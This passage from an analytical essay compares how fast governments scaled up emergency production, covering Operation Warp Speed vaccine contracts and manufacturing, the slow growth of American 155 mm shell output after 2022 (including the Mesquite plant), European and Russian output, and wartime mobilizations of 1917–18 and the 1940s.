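| Moderna | messenger RNA | August 2020, $1.2 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | viral vector | August 2020, $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
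| AstraZeneca/Oxford | viral vector | October 2020, $1.2 billion | none |
| Novavax | protein | July 2020, $1.6 billion | none |
| Sanofi/GSK | protein | July 2020, $1.8 billion | none |

Of the three vaccine types, only protein vaccines had a long record of use, for example against hepatitis B. If the program had backed only protein vaccines, it would have had no authorized vaccine by the end of 2021. The portfolio's diversity was limited, however, because all six candidates targeted the spike protein. All six would probably have failed if antibodies against the spike had not protected people.

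Companies are reluctant to invest in vaccines because, once they have paid for research and a factory, a government can refuse to pay more than the cost of making each dose. The contracts protected companies from this by committing the government to a purchase in advance. Moderna's contract promised $12.25 a dose for the first 100 million doses, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021. It also gave the government options on another 400 million doses, so it could buy more of a successful vaccine without negotiating from scratch. The government used the first two options in December and February.

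### Overlapping trials and at-risk production

Vaccine trials normally have three phases. The first tests safety in fewer than 100 people, the second looks for side effects and signs of effectiveness in a larger group, and the third compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands of people. Companies usually study the results of one phase before they pay for the next. One company told GAO that it would normally take six months to review its phase 2 data, but took three weeks for its Covid-19 vaccine. Five of the six companies had started phase 3 by January 2021, all before finishing phase 1.

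The companies all ran the small early trials and saved time mainly by shortening the gaps between phases, running some animal studies alongside human trials, and relying on safety data from earlier vaccines of the same type. The FDA also granted emergency authorization after a median of two months' follow-up, while an application for a full licence typically includes at least six months.

One company told GAO that the rushed schedule left it no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed. If half the amount had worked equally well, the same quantity of bulk vaccine would have supplied twice as many doses.

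At-risk production was the program's most expensive way to save time. The government paid all the companies except Pfizer for reaching production milestones before authorization, so they could equip plants and order materials during the trials. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to vaccines. Three of the companies still had no authorization a year later. Their first production contracts were worth $4.6 billion, though the government could limit its loss by ending a contract early.

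A later case suggests how much time this saved. In March 2021 the government paid Merck to adapt two plants for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The plant meant to fill vials took seven months to start work, and the one meant to make the vaccine itself produced nothing that year. If Moderna's contractors had also waited for authorization, its first large deliveries might have come in the second half of 2021. Merck may have been slower than those contractors would have been, because it had to compete for equipment with plants that were already running.

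### Priority ratings again

The government also gave its vaccine contracts priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of others and finance industrial capacity. The modern system has only two ratings, DO and the higher DX, and the vaccine contracts received DO. A company with a rated contract must pass the rating on to its suppliers, who cannot charge extra for filling rated orders first. One rated order forced Catalent, a contract manufacturer that fills vials, to break its agreement to package a drug for thyroid eye disease.

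By March 2021 all six vaccines had priority ratings. As with the wartime A-1 rating, suppliers could not use the ratings to decide which vaccine maker should get a scarce filter first, although companies could now ask officials to settle disputes. Most of the vaccine companies told GAO that the ratings helped them, but officials reported that rated orders were beginning to crowd out producers of other medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine. In June the government withdrew the ratings from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi.

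### What Pfizer did without development money

Pfizer took no American money for development. It had already begun trials in the United States and Germany when it signed its contract in July 2020, and the government would pay only for doses that Pfizer delivered after authorization. Pfizer would almost certainly have had its vaccine ready by December 2020 without Operation Warp Speed, so the date of the first authorization is a poor measure of how much time the program saved. The vaccine still had public support, because BioNTech received €475 million from the German government and the European Union for trials and factories.

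Pfizer also had its own plants. In May 2020 it announced that it would spend $150 million to make room for the vaccine at sites in Missouri, Massachusetts, Michigan and Belgium, and hire contractors to make more of its existing medicines. Pfizer was funding at-risk production with private money, although the American order for 100 million doses reduced the risk from July.

Moderna, by contrast, had never sold a product and had no commercial factory. Before signing a production contract with Moderna, the government had awarded it about $955 million for development, trials and early manufacturing. By the end of February 2021, American plants had supplied 55 million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 48 million of Pfizer's. Without Moderna, the country would have had less than half as many doses that winter. The development money accounts for at most that difference, since Moderna might have found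 other investors.

The program may have slowed Pfizer down. Pfizer had refused a priority rating in July, then ran short of some supplies and asked for help. Bown suggests priority orders for the other vaccines may have caused the shortage. Pfizer's second contract, signed on 22 December, included a DO priority rating. In February the new administration extended Pfizer's priority to filtration equipment and filling pumps.

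### What existed before 2020

The companies could design their vaccines within weeks of receiving the sequence because much of the science already existed. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that a chemical change to messenger RNA could keep it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. In October 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958 as ARPA, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its messenger-RNA technology.

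Researchers had also studied two related coronaviruses, which caused the SARS and MERS outbreaks. A coronavirus's spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies work best if they recognize the earlier shape. In 2017 a team that included government scientists published a way to hold the MERS spike in that shape by changing two of its amino acids. Pfizer and Moderna used the same change in their vaccines.

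The trials also had a head start. The National Institutes of Health had paid for networks of clinics to test HIV vaccines and other treatments, and in the summer of 2020 it combined several of these networks to recruit volunteers for Covid-19 trials. The clinics already had trained staff and links to local communities.

The next table adds this earlier work to the lead time.

| Start | First authorization (December 2020) | 100 million doses (February 2021) |
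|---|---|---|
| Modified messenger RNA (2005) | 15 years | 16 years |
| Defense grant to Moderna (October 2013) | 7 years 2 months | 7 years 4 months |
| Stabilized MERS spike (2017) | 3 years | 4 years |
| Sequence of the new virus (January 2020) | 11 months | 13 months |
| Launch of the program (May 2020) | 7 months | 9 months |

The vaccine took about as long to develop as an ordinary one, counting from the defense grant. The 11-month figure, which counts from the sequence, is the right one for a government that has a nearly finished technology and faces a virus similar to ones its scientists already know. It would be a poor forecast for a disease like HIV, for which decades of research have not produced a vaccine.

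### Why manufacturing was slow

Designing the vaccine took weeks, but manufacturing was still limiting supply more than a year after the sequence arrived. Production usually involves at least two plants, one to make the active material in bulk and another to put it into sterile vials, a step called fill and finish. Most of the world's capacity was already in use before the pandemic. Bown and Bollyky count nearly 100 facilities in the supply chains of six Covid-19 vaccines, and many of the companies had to find one another during the crisis.

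Moderna relied on contract manufacturers, with Lonza making its bulk vaccine in New Hampshire and Catalent filling vials in Indiana. Before a contractor can start production, the vaccine company has to teach it the process, a step called technology transfer. For a simple drug, the chemical formula may be almost enough, but a vaccine depends much more on how it is made, so the contractor has to show regulators that different crews can repeatedly produce the same result. Pfizer avoided some of this work by using its own sites, but it still had to refit them for a new product.

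The plants also needed large quantities of specialized supplies, and a shortage of any one could limit production. *Unpacking the mRNA Supply Chain* notes that the main ingredients of messenger-RNA vaccines, such as enzymes and the fatty particles that carry the RNA, come from a limited number of suppliers. Representatives of one vaccine plant told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually shipped within a week. The plant had trouble getting chemicals and the disposable bags that line its production tanks.

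By March 2021 most of the companies said that shortages were no longer holding up production. Bown, however, considers input shortages one reason that manufacturers struggled to expand that year. Both accounts can be right, because priority ratings protected American vaccine plants by putting their orders ahead of those from foreign plants and makers of other medicines. The fixed price for rated orders also gave suppliers little incentive to expand. The government did pay some suppliers, including makers of glass vials, to add capacity.

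Weekly releases averaged 8 million doses from December to mid-February and 24 million from mid-February to late March. Plants begun after the December authorizations could hardly have contributed by late March, so most of the increase must have come from plants that companies had started preparing in 2020, as crews got more vaccine from each batch and new filling lines opened.

American output later levelled off. Plants in the European Union overtook the American total in May 2021, and those in India did so in June. By the end of the year American plants had made about 1 billion doses, compared with more than 2.5 billion in the European Union. The American government had signed its contracts mainly to supply Americans, and by the spring it expected to have enough for every adult. Like the tank plants in 1943, the vaccine plants might have produced more if the government had ordered more.

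### The failure at Emergent's Baltimore plant

In 2012 the government set up reserve production centers that were supposed to switch quickly to whatever vaccine an emergency required. One was a plant in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions, which in 2020 took on the bulk production of both viral-vector vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's.

In March 2021 the plant had to shut down for four months because of poor manufacturing practices. According to Bown, the failure and later expiry dates led to the destruction of about 195 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and 105 million of AstraZeneca's. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed one dose and AstraZeneca's two, so the destroyed doses could have covered almost 250 million people. The loss to Americans was much smaller, because the FDA did not authorize AstraZeneca's vaccine that year and Pfizer and Moderna soon supplied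 enough for most adults, but other countries could have used the doses.

Military quality-control staff were already filling in at Emergent's plant because the company had not hired enough of its own. They were due to leave in mid-February, but the government extended their stay until mid-April. A reserve plant evidently needs experienced workers as well as a building, and they are hard to keep without regular production.

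The government had backed two viral-vector vaccines partly in case one failed, but it let both depend on Emergent for their American bulk supply. After the shutdown, AstraZeneca had to move production elsewhere, and a plant in the Netherlands became the only source of bulk material for Johnson & Johnson's American vials.

### What more capacity would have been worth

According to Bown, the economist Amrita Ahuja and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the United States should have backed 27 vaccine candidates and spent more than three times the $18 billion it committed to its six candidates in 2020. That implies at least $36 billion of additional spending. In their model, the expected benefits to the country would have exceeded this cost.

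The estimate is plausible because the pandemic was killing hundreds of thousands of people a month worldwide and causing trillions of dollars in economic losses. A plant that turned out to be useless would have cost very little compared with the losses from even a short delay.

It is less clear how many extra doses the money could have bought by early 2021. Twenty-seven candidates would have competed for bags, filters and experienced staff that six were already struggling to find. The extra spending would have helped most if much of it had gone to the makers of the bags and filters in spring 2020, before the vaccine companies placed their orders.

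## Artillery shells for Ukraine since 2022

Artillery shells should have been easier to produce than Covid-19 vaccines, because the United States already had a proven design and working factories. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants were making about 14,000 shells a month in 155 mm, NATO's standard heavy artillery calibre. That roughly covered what American forces fired in training. Ukrainian gunners were firing about 8,000 shells a day (White, *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*, 2026), so a year of American production would have lasted them three weeks.

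The Army aimed to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. The best evidence of its progress is the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026). Its main finding, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*, is that the Army was making 36,000 shells a month in March 2026, 49 months after the invasion. In the 1940s, American munitions output as a whole peaked 41 months after its funded start.

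### Targets, capacity and output

Officials quote figures for capacity, output and deliveries, often without saying which they mean. Capacity is what the plants could make if everything ran as planned, output is what they do make, and deliveries are what reaches the army that will fire the shells.

Deliveries can far exceed output while stocks last. American stocks fell by more than 3.6 million shells in the four years after the invasion, mostly because of gifts to Ukraine, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). At an output of 36,000 a month, replacing them would take more than eight years, even if none were used in the meantime.

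The U.S. Army's targets for shell production slipped several times. Its acquisition chief promised 60,000 shells a month by the summer of 2024 and 100,000 by the end of 2025 (Hurd 2023, *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*). A February 2024 schedule, reproduced in Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, moved the 60,000 target to October 2024 and added a target of 75,000 for April 2025. By mid-2025 the Army expected to reach 100,000 in early 2026, and it later delayed that to the middle of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

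| Date | Monthly rate reported | Target in force |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | about 14,000 | none |
| November 2023 | 28,000 | 60,000 by summer 2024 |
| Late 2024 | 40,000 | 60,000 by October 2024 |
| June 2025 | 40,000 | 75,000 by April 2025 |
| February 2026 | 56,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |

The 56,000 figure looks like planned capacity, so output probably did not fall by a third between February and March 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* takes the figure from testimony to Congress about what the Army was able to make. The two Pennsylvania plants that forge shell bodies, at Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, had planned rates of 35,000 and 21,000, which add up to 56,000.

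The 36,000 figure appears to be output, since in March Scranton was making 15,000 bodies a month and Wilkes-Barre 21,000. A third plant, at Ingersoll in Canada, was making about 10,000, but these do not seem to be in the total, perhaps because few had yet become finished shells. Adding them gives 46,000, the number of bodies White reports. The Army's earlier figure of 40,000 may have come from a good month or been a rounded estimate. On any of these readings, output barely grew between late 2024 and March 2026.

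Later information is mostly about plans. Vandiver reported in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the Army expected the three working plants to reach a combined capacity of 71,000 bodies a month by September 2026. Scranton would have to more than double its March rate in six months. The Army also proposed to get 20,000 a month from a troubled new plant in Mesquite, Texas, and 9,000 from other suppliers that it expects to be available by December 2028. These add up to 100,000. If the whole plan works, the Army will reach its goal 38 months late, almost seven years after the invasion.

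### How the limiting factor moved

A shell passes through several factories on its way to the gun.

- Steel arrives from Ohio in bars weighing about 2,000 pounds.
- At the forging plants, workers heat pieces of steel and press them into hollow bodies. Machines then cut the bodies to their final shape and fit a metal band that grips the grooves inside the gun barrel.
- Filling plants pour melted explosive into the bodies, seal them and pack them.
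- Other plants make the propellant, which burns behind the shell and drives it out of the barrel.
- The fuze, which sets off the explosive, travels separately. Soldiers fit it to the nose before firing.

Making more shells requires more of every input. A supplier chart from NDIA, an American defence industry association, shows a ratio of four propellant charges to each shell, so 100,000 shells a month would require 400,000 charges.

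The first gains came from existing plants. The Scranton plant went from one shift to three and ran almost around the clock, and the Army added buildings and equipment at other sites. These changes helped double output by November 2023.

The Army then needed explosives. The United States had not made TNT since 1986, and some of its imports came from Russia and Ukraine, Defense One reports. The Army found other suppliers, including firms in Poland, Australia and India, and paid for a new American TNT plant.

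Major General John Reim, who runs the Army's ammunition programs, said in Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025) that propelling charges quickly became the next limiting factor on the way to 100,000. They require a high grade of nitrocellulose, an explosive material made from plant fibre. No American factory could produce it, so the Army imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. The Army also revived an older charge that uses a different grade, and opened two plants to make it.

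By March 2026 the shortage was again in forged metal bodies, which the inspector general identified as the limiting factor, according to Army Times. Filling plants had expanded faster. One opened in Arkansas in April 2025 and should fill 50,000 shells a month at full rate, according to Shephard Media's *US and Europe continue moves to boost 155mm munitions production*. Another opened in Kansas a year later with a planned rate of 12,000 a month, as Chambers reports in *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* (2026). These two plants alone could eventually fill more bodies than all the forges made in March 2026.

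The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Altman treats this as passing the goal of 100,000, but finishing that many shells also requires as many shell bodies.

Howitzer barrels may be the next constraint. According to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026), Ukraine was wearing out more than 30 barrels of one type a month in 2024, and a single American arsenal makes them. In October 2026 the Army began looking for companies that could make up to 10 more a month within three years.

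### The Mesquite plant

The Army was counting on the Mesquite plant for 30,000 shell bodies a month, almost a third of its goal. In the autumn of 2022, General Dynamics, which also runs the Scranton plant, offered the Army a production line from the Turkish company Repkon, with a machine that spins hot steel and squeezes it into shape. The line was already available, and Army officials thought adapting it would be faster than ordering new equipment.

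ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* is based on internal documents and interviews with 36 current and former company and government employees. Repkon had designed the line for the M107, an older shell made of different steel, and had never used it for the M795 that the Army wanted. Repkon would not let the Army inspect the lines its other customers were running. General Dynamics had proposed buying one line, but the Army decided to buy three.

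| Date | Event | Months since first contract |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Army awards the first contract | 0 |
| June 2023 | Army sends its first formal letter about delays | 7 |
| April 2024 | Company fails to hold the test meant to show that its shells meet the specifications | 17 |
| May 2024 | Plant opens | 18 |
| August 2025 | Army halts work on two of the three lines | 33 |
| March 2026 | Plant has still made no acceptable bodies | 40 |
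| 2027 | Company expects to start production | 50 or more |

Former workers described presses that misshaped nearly every shell and a spinning machine that often cracked the steel. Robot arms caught fire or smashed into other equipment. General Dynamics disputes ProPublica's account and says it met or exceeded its requirements, but the Army accepted the inspector general's finding that the plant had made no usable parts.

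The inspector general puts the cost at $469 million and the Army at $533 million. The Army let work resume on 3 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026) reports. Two months later, Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026) reported that the company had decided to part with Repkon and put in its own money. General Dynamics is returning to the method the Army passed over in 2022, replacing most of the Turkish machines with traditional ones like those at Scranton.

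Accepting unproven equipment was not necessarily foolish. The Manhattan Project took similar risks, but it pursued several processes at once. The Army bought three copies of one untested line, and all three had the same faults. Buying one Repkon line and two traditional ones would have been a better bet.

Even with traditional machines, the Army might have missed the October 2025 deadline. It also awarded the contract for the Ingersoll plant in 2022, and that plant opened around October 2024. In March 2026 Ingersoll was making two-thirds of its planned 15,000 shell bodies a month. Scranton, despite decades of experience, was producing at less than half its planned rate because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Mesquite accounted for 30,000 of the 64,000 shells a month that the Army was short in March, so the program would have been well behind even if Mesquite had produced as planned.

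### Europe's million shells

In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within twelve months. They delivered about half by the deadline and reached the million around the end of 2024, about nine months late. Shells from national stocks counted toward the pledge, so the delivery dates are weak evidence of how fast European factories expanded.

The EU passed the Act in Support of Ammunition Production in July 2023, with a budget of about €500 million to help the factories. Roughly three-quarters of the grants went to propellant and explosives, the same materials that were limiting American production. The European Commission expected capacity to reach two million shells a year by the end of 2025, compared with about 300,000 before the invasion. Output could be much lower, since a plant needs orders and propellant to run at capacity.

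One of the largest new plants is in Unterlüß, in northern Germany. The German arms company Rheinmetall broke ground there in February 2024 and opened the plant 18 months later, in August 2025. It planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025 and to reach 350,000 a year in 2027. That would be about 29,000 a month, almost the same as the plan for Mesquite.

The Mesquite plant also opened 18 months after its first contract, so an opening date is weak evidence that shells will follow. Rheinmetall had better reason to expect them, because it had made ammunition at Unterlüß for decades and had a large long-term order from the German government. Even if the Unterlüß plant keeps to its schedule, it will have taken about three years from ground-breaking to full production.

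France has moved more slowly. It made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement* (2026). In November 2026 the government ordered an expansion meant to raise this to 150,000 in 2029, seven years after the invasion. The expansion includes a new installation for casting explosives and two units for machining shell bodies. But France too could run short of shell bodies, because the only French company that can forge them went into receivership in October 2026 and the government was still looking for a buyer.

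### Russian output

Russia began the war with more working shell factories and much larger stocks of old ammunition. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that it was producing about 250,000 artillery rounds a month. A few months earlier, the United States had reported producing 28,000 a month, about a ninth as many.

Russia does not publish its shell output, and outside estimates count different things. Some estimates for 2024 were about two million shells, counting new ones for the main 122 mm and 152 mm guns. Others reached 4.5 million by including old shells that Russian factories had repaired. Repaired shells are just as useful at the front, but Russia can only repair as many as it has in storage. Imports from North Korea also increase deliveries without increasing Russian production.

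The comparison is also imperfect because a 122 mm shell is much smaller than a 155 mm one. Still, even the low estimates put Russia far ahead of the United States in 2024.

### Why production grew so slowly

The loss of suppliers is probably the most important cause of the delay. For decades the United States bought so few shells that a few old plants and foreign explosives were enough. When demand rose, the Army had to find or rebuild several industries at once, and even with funding it could not quickly replace a closed TNT plant. Reim told Breaking Defense that much of the equipment for new plants came from specialized foreign makers with long backlogs. The small machine-tool firms of 1940 had delayed war production in a similar way.

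Peacetime contracting rules caused some of the delay, but Mesquite is a poor example of this. In December 2022 Congress suspended the usual requirement for competition on contracts related to Ukraine and made it easier for companies to start work before agreeing on final terms. The Army used these powers at Mesquite, where a slower review might have exposed the problem with the machines. The Army's contracting office maintains that it had the necessary approvals and did not need to invite other bids.

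Looser rules did not make construction fast either. In August 2025 the Army awarded a $635 million contract for a new shell-filling complex in Iowa without competition and before settling the terms (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). It broke ground in July 2026 (Chambers 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). The eleven months between the award and the groundbreaking were longer than the nine months it took on average to build an entire shell-loading plant in the Second World War. The new complex is more automated and probably needed more design work, but the Army did not award the contract until three and a half years after the invasion.

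The Army spent some of that time waiting for money. Hurd reports that in November 2023 the goal of 100,000 still depended largely on a $3.1 billion request that Congress had not approved. Congress passed the aid bill in April 2024. Counting from then, the Army had been at work for 23 months by March 2026, which makes its record look less bad, but Mesquite and the first expansions were funded much earlier.

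Short contracts can discourage companies from building plants that may soon stand idle. The Pentagon long bought munitions one year at a time, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. In 2026 it began signing seven-year agreements with guaranteed minimum purchases, but those reported in ExecutiveGov's *DOW Inks 7-Year Deals With GD, Lockheed on PAC-3, THAAD* are for missile interceptors, not shells. Short contracts explain less about the American shell program than about Europe's private shell makers, because the U.S. government paid for most of the new American plants.

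Companies had good reason to worry that demand would not last. A former Army official told ProPublica in June 2026 that the war with Iran had shifted attention to interceptors and put ordinary ammunition "back on the back burner". But the Army was still investing in November 2026, when it chose eleven companies to compete for up to $4.17 billion of construction at its ammunition plants over five years, according to UA.News' *The U.S. will invest more than $4 billion*.

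Unlike in 1942, neither the United States nor any EU country stopped civilian production to make room for weapons. This probably made little difference to shell output, because a ban on new cars would have freed workers and steel but not the forging presses or nitrocellulose that the Army lacked. The program also took up less than a hundredth of 1 percent of American national output. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver, or about $1.3 billion a year.

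## What the cases share and where they differ

The shell program started with a proven design and working factories, yet 40 months after its first large contract it was making little more than a third of its target. The Covid-19 vaccine program reached its target in about a year, although it started without an authorized product. The table compares both with the other cases, and its last three columns are in months. "Spring" counts as April and "summer" as July. Where a program had a single goal, such as landing on the Moon, its first usable output also counts as reaching scale.

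| Case | Trigger | Funded start | First usable output | Scale | Trigger to funding | Funding to first output | Funding to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American combat aircraft, 1917–18 | declaration of war, April 1917 | spring 1917 | August 1918 | not reached by November 1918 | about 0 | 16 | over 19 |
| All American munitions | fall of France, June 1940 | June 1940 | already in production | peak, November 1943 | 0 | – | 41 |
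| Detroit tank plant | fall of France | August 1940 | after April 1941 | peak, December 1942 | 2 | over 8 | 28 |
| Willow Run bombers | fall of France | early 1941 | September 1942 | peak, spring 1944 | about 8 | about 19 | about 38 |
| Liberty ships | shipping losses, 1940 | by April 1941 | December 1941 | best year, 1943 | unclear | 8 | about 27 |
| Airborne search radar | fall of France | November 1940 | spring 1942 | autumn 1943 | 5 | 17 | about 35 |
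| SCR-584 radar | fall of France | November 1940 | February 1944 | June 1944 | 5 | 39 | 43 |
| Proximity fuze | fall of France | August 1940 | January 1943 | 1943–44 | 2 | 29 | 36 to 48 |
| Penicillin | Oxford group's visit, summer 1941 | December 1941 | spring 1943 | June 1944 | 5 | 16 | 30 |
| Atomic bomb | British report, July 1941 | December 1942 | August 1945 | same | 17 | 32 | 32 |
| Explorer 1 | Sputnik, October 1957 | November 1957 | January 1958 | same | 1 | under 3 | under 3 |
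| Polaris | none; began before Sputnik | December 1956 | November 1960 | full-range missile, 1962 | – | 47 | 61 to 72 |
| Apollo | Gagarin's flight, April 1961 | summer 1961 | July 1969 | same | 3 | 96 | 96 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | virus sequence, January 2020 | May 2020 | December 2020 | 300 million doses, about May 2021 | 4 | 7 | 11 to 12 |
| American artillery shells | invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | November 2022 | already in production | not reached by March 2026 | 9 | – | over 40 |

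The nine Second World War programs in the table all took between about 27 and 48 months to go from funding to scale, although they ranged from cargo ships to an atomic bomb. The programs competed for the same machine tools and skilled workers, which probably explains part of the similarity. The war also ended 62 months after June 1940, so a program that needed six years would have been recorded as a failure rather than a slow success.

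Some of the dates are disputable. Counting the atomic bomb from October 1941, when Roosevelt ordered a serious investigation, adds 14 months to its lead time. Counting the shell program from April 2024, when Congress passed the main aid bill, cuts its lead time from 40 months to 23. The first production SCR-584 appeared nine months before the radar's first battle. The funded start date for penicillin is only a proxy.

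### How the ranking changes with the start date

The next table compares the time to first usable output for six programs that had to develop something new.

| Program | From funded start | From trigger | From earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | under 3 months | under 4 months | 3 to 4 years (satellite plan, 1954) |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 7 months | 11 months | 15 years (modified messenger RNA, 2005) |
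| Penicillin | 16 months | 21 months | 15 years (Fleming's discovery, 1928) |
| Atomic bomb | 32 months | 49 months | about 7 years (discovery of fission, 1938) |
| SCR-584 | 39 months | 44 months | about 7 years (Army radar demonstration, 1937) |
| Apollo | 96 months | 99 months | 14 years (F-1 engine, 1955) |

Counting from the trigger instead of the funded start changes the order only by moving the atomic bomb behind the SCR-584, because 17 months passed between the British report and Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants. Counting from earlier work moves the vaccine and penicillin from second and third place to the bottom, behind the Moon landing. That comparison is rough, because the 1955 engine was already an engineering project while the 2005 discovery was a laboratory result. But it shows that when a crash program is short, someone had often nearly solved the problem before the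 crisis began.

### The American mobilization of 1917–18

The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the fighting stopped 19 months later. The Army started with nearly 600,000 modern rifles and 900 field guns, enough for about 500,000 men, according to *The War with Germany* (Ayres, 1919), an official statistical summary. But it soon had to plan for a force of up to five million. Schubert, in an Army history, slightly overstates the lack of preparation by writing that the country went to war without stockpiles of equipment or plans for creating them.

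Very few American-made heavy weapons reached the front.

| Item | Total | American-made |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces the Army received in France | 3,499 | 477 |
| Artillery pieces on the firing line | 2,251 | 130 |
| Artillery rounds fired, including training | 8,116,000 | 208,327 |
| Combat aircraft sent to the front zone | 2,698 | 667 |

American gunners fired only 8,400 of the American-made rounds in battle.

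One difficulty was that a new army needs most of its equipment at once. The US Army planned 42 divisions, which needed about 3,200 light field guns, including reserves and guns in transit. Replacing losses after that would take only about 100 guns a month. Factories that made 100 a month would need 32 months to equip the army. Factories that made 400 a month would need only eight, but would then have four times the capacity required. In June 1917 the government decided to buy guns from France and Britain and send those countries steel, copper and other materials in return. American divisions ready for the front always had enough light artillery as a result.

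American output was rising fast when the war ended. Factories had completed 1,642 artillery pieces by the armistice and more than 3,000 by the end of April 1919, partly because hundreds of nearly finished guns had been waiting for a single component. They had made 64 light tanks by the armistice and 778 by the end of March. They had also built 3,227 De Havilland-4 bombers, the only combat aircraft they made in quantity, and were making more than 1,100 a month. Only about a fifth of these had reached the front zone.

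If the Second World War program had stopped after nineteen months, it would have looked much like the First World War program. Nineteen months after June 1940, munitions output had only just begun to rise steeply from less than a fifth of its peak, but by nineteen months after Pearl Harbor it had reached 86 percent. Much of the apparent difference between the two wars comes from the 18 months of funded work before Pearl Harbor.

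The United States was not unusually slow to produce arms after entering the war in 1917. In its first 20 months at war, it produced less light artillery than Britain had in its first 20 months, but more heavy artillery and more shells. American factories had something of a head start, however, because they had been filling Allied orders before 1917.

Those Allied orders also created something close to a controlled experiment. The Army's standard rifle was the Springfield, and its makers could not raise output much above 1,000 a day. Several other American plants were just finishing large orders for the British Enfield rifle. The Army adapted the Enfield to American ammunition, and the plants began producing it in August 1917, four months after the United States declared war. By the armistice they had made nearly 2.3 million, or roughly 5,000 a day. The Army used both rifles for the same purpose,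 and the main difference was that the Enfield already had large factories.

### Testing the explanations

The cases can rule out some simple explanations for fast mobilization, but they cannot show how much each factor contributed, because there are only 15 rows, several overlap, and the likely causes often occurred together.

Repeating a known design was not reliably faster than inventing something. Ordinary munitions took longer to reach their peak than penicillin took to reach full military supply, and the shell program was slower than either. A country that already makes a product has some output from the first day, but a large increase still requires new plants. Invention and replication differed more in how certain they were to succeed than in speed. In 1940 the Army could be fairly sure that a new shell-loading plant would eventually work, while nobody could promise that a plutonium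 bomb would explode.

Work done before the crisis is the best-supported explanation for short lead times. It helps explain the Enfield, Explorer 1 and the vaccines, and why the wartime influenza vaccine succeeded while the anthrax work fell short. But knowledge alone was not enough. In 1917 the Allies shared their aircraft designs as soon as the United States entered the war, yet American-built combat planes took 16 months to reach the front. Designers had to rework the planes for American engines, and factories had to learn to build them.

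Idle capacity probably helped in 1940, when millions of Americans were out of work. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew faster when there were more unemployed people to hire. But the United States also had early funding in 1940, so it is unclear from that case whether funding or idle workers mattered more. The vaccine program reached its target in a year even though most of the world's vaccine plants were already busy. Unlike a whole war economy, a small program can outbid other users for the few plants it needs.

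Legal power to stop civilian production helps when civilians and the armed forces need the same thing. In 1918 the War Department owned all the wool in the country. It estimated its needs for September 1918 to June 1919 at 246 million pounds and left 15 million for civilians. Ordinary factories could turn that wool into uniforms, but requisitioning steel could not make up for missing gun plants. The Explorer 1 project moved quickly without a ban on civilian production, and the vaccine program needed only priority ratings. The evidence that such bans help mobilize a whole economy is weaker, because the American ban on new cars came within weeks of Pearl Harbor, and the shock of the attack may have mattered as much as the ban.

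The fast programs often tolerated waste, but doing so did not guarantee speed. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed gained time because they funded several methods and at least one worked, while the Army at Mesquite bought three copies of the same unproven production line.

A government was the main buyer in every case, so the cases cannot show the effect of having a single customer. Measuring that effect would require comparing them with crash programs that had to sell their products to millions of households or firms.

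### Counting the failures

One way to correct for remembering only successes is to count how many projects worked in groups that a government chose in advance. In 1917 the United States selected four Allied combat aircraft to build. Only the De Havilland-4 reached the front in quantity, and the Bristol fighter became unsafe when engineers fitted a heavier American engine. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that OSRD planned pilot plants for five ways of making bomb material in early 1942, and that two had failed by early 1943. One of the two wartime routes to penicillin worked. Three of the six Warp Speed vaccines had American authorization by the end of 2021.

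That makes eight successes out of 17. The groups are too different for this to be a general success rate, but a government that expects its chosen project to succeed on schedule is probably too optimistic.

The vaccines also show why a portfolio is faster than a typical project. A government that picked one of the six candidates at random would have had a 50 percent chance of having no authorized vaccine 19 months after the program began. With two candidates the chance falls to 20 percent, and with three to 5 percent. Officials would not have chosen at random, and some candidates shared a technology. Still, the two quickest candidates took seven months, while half of the six took more than 19.

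### OSRD and Operation Warp Speed

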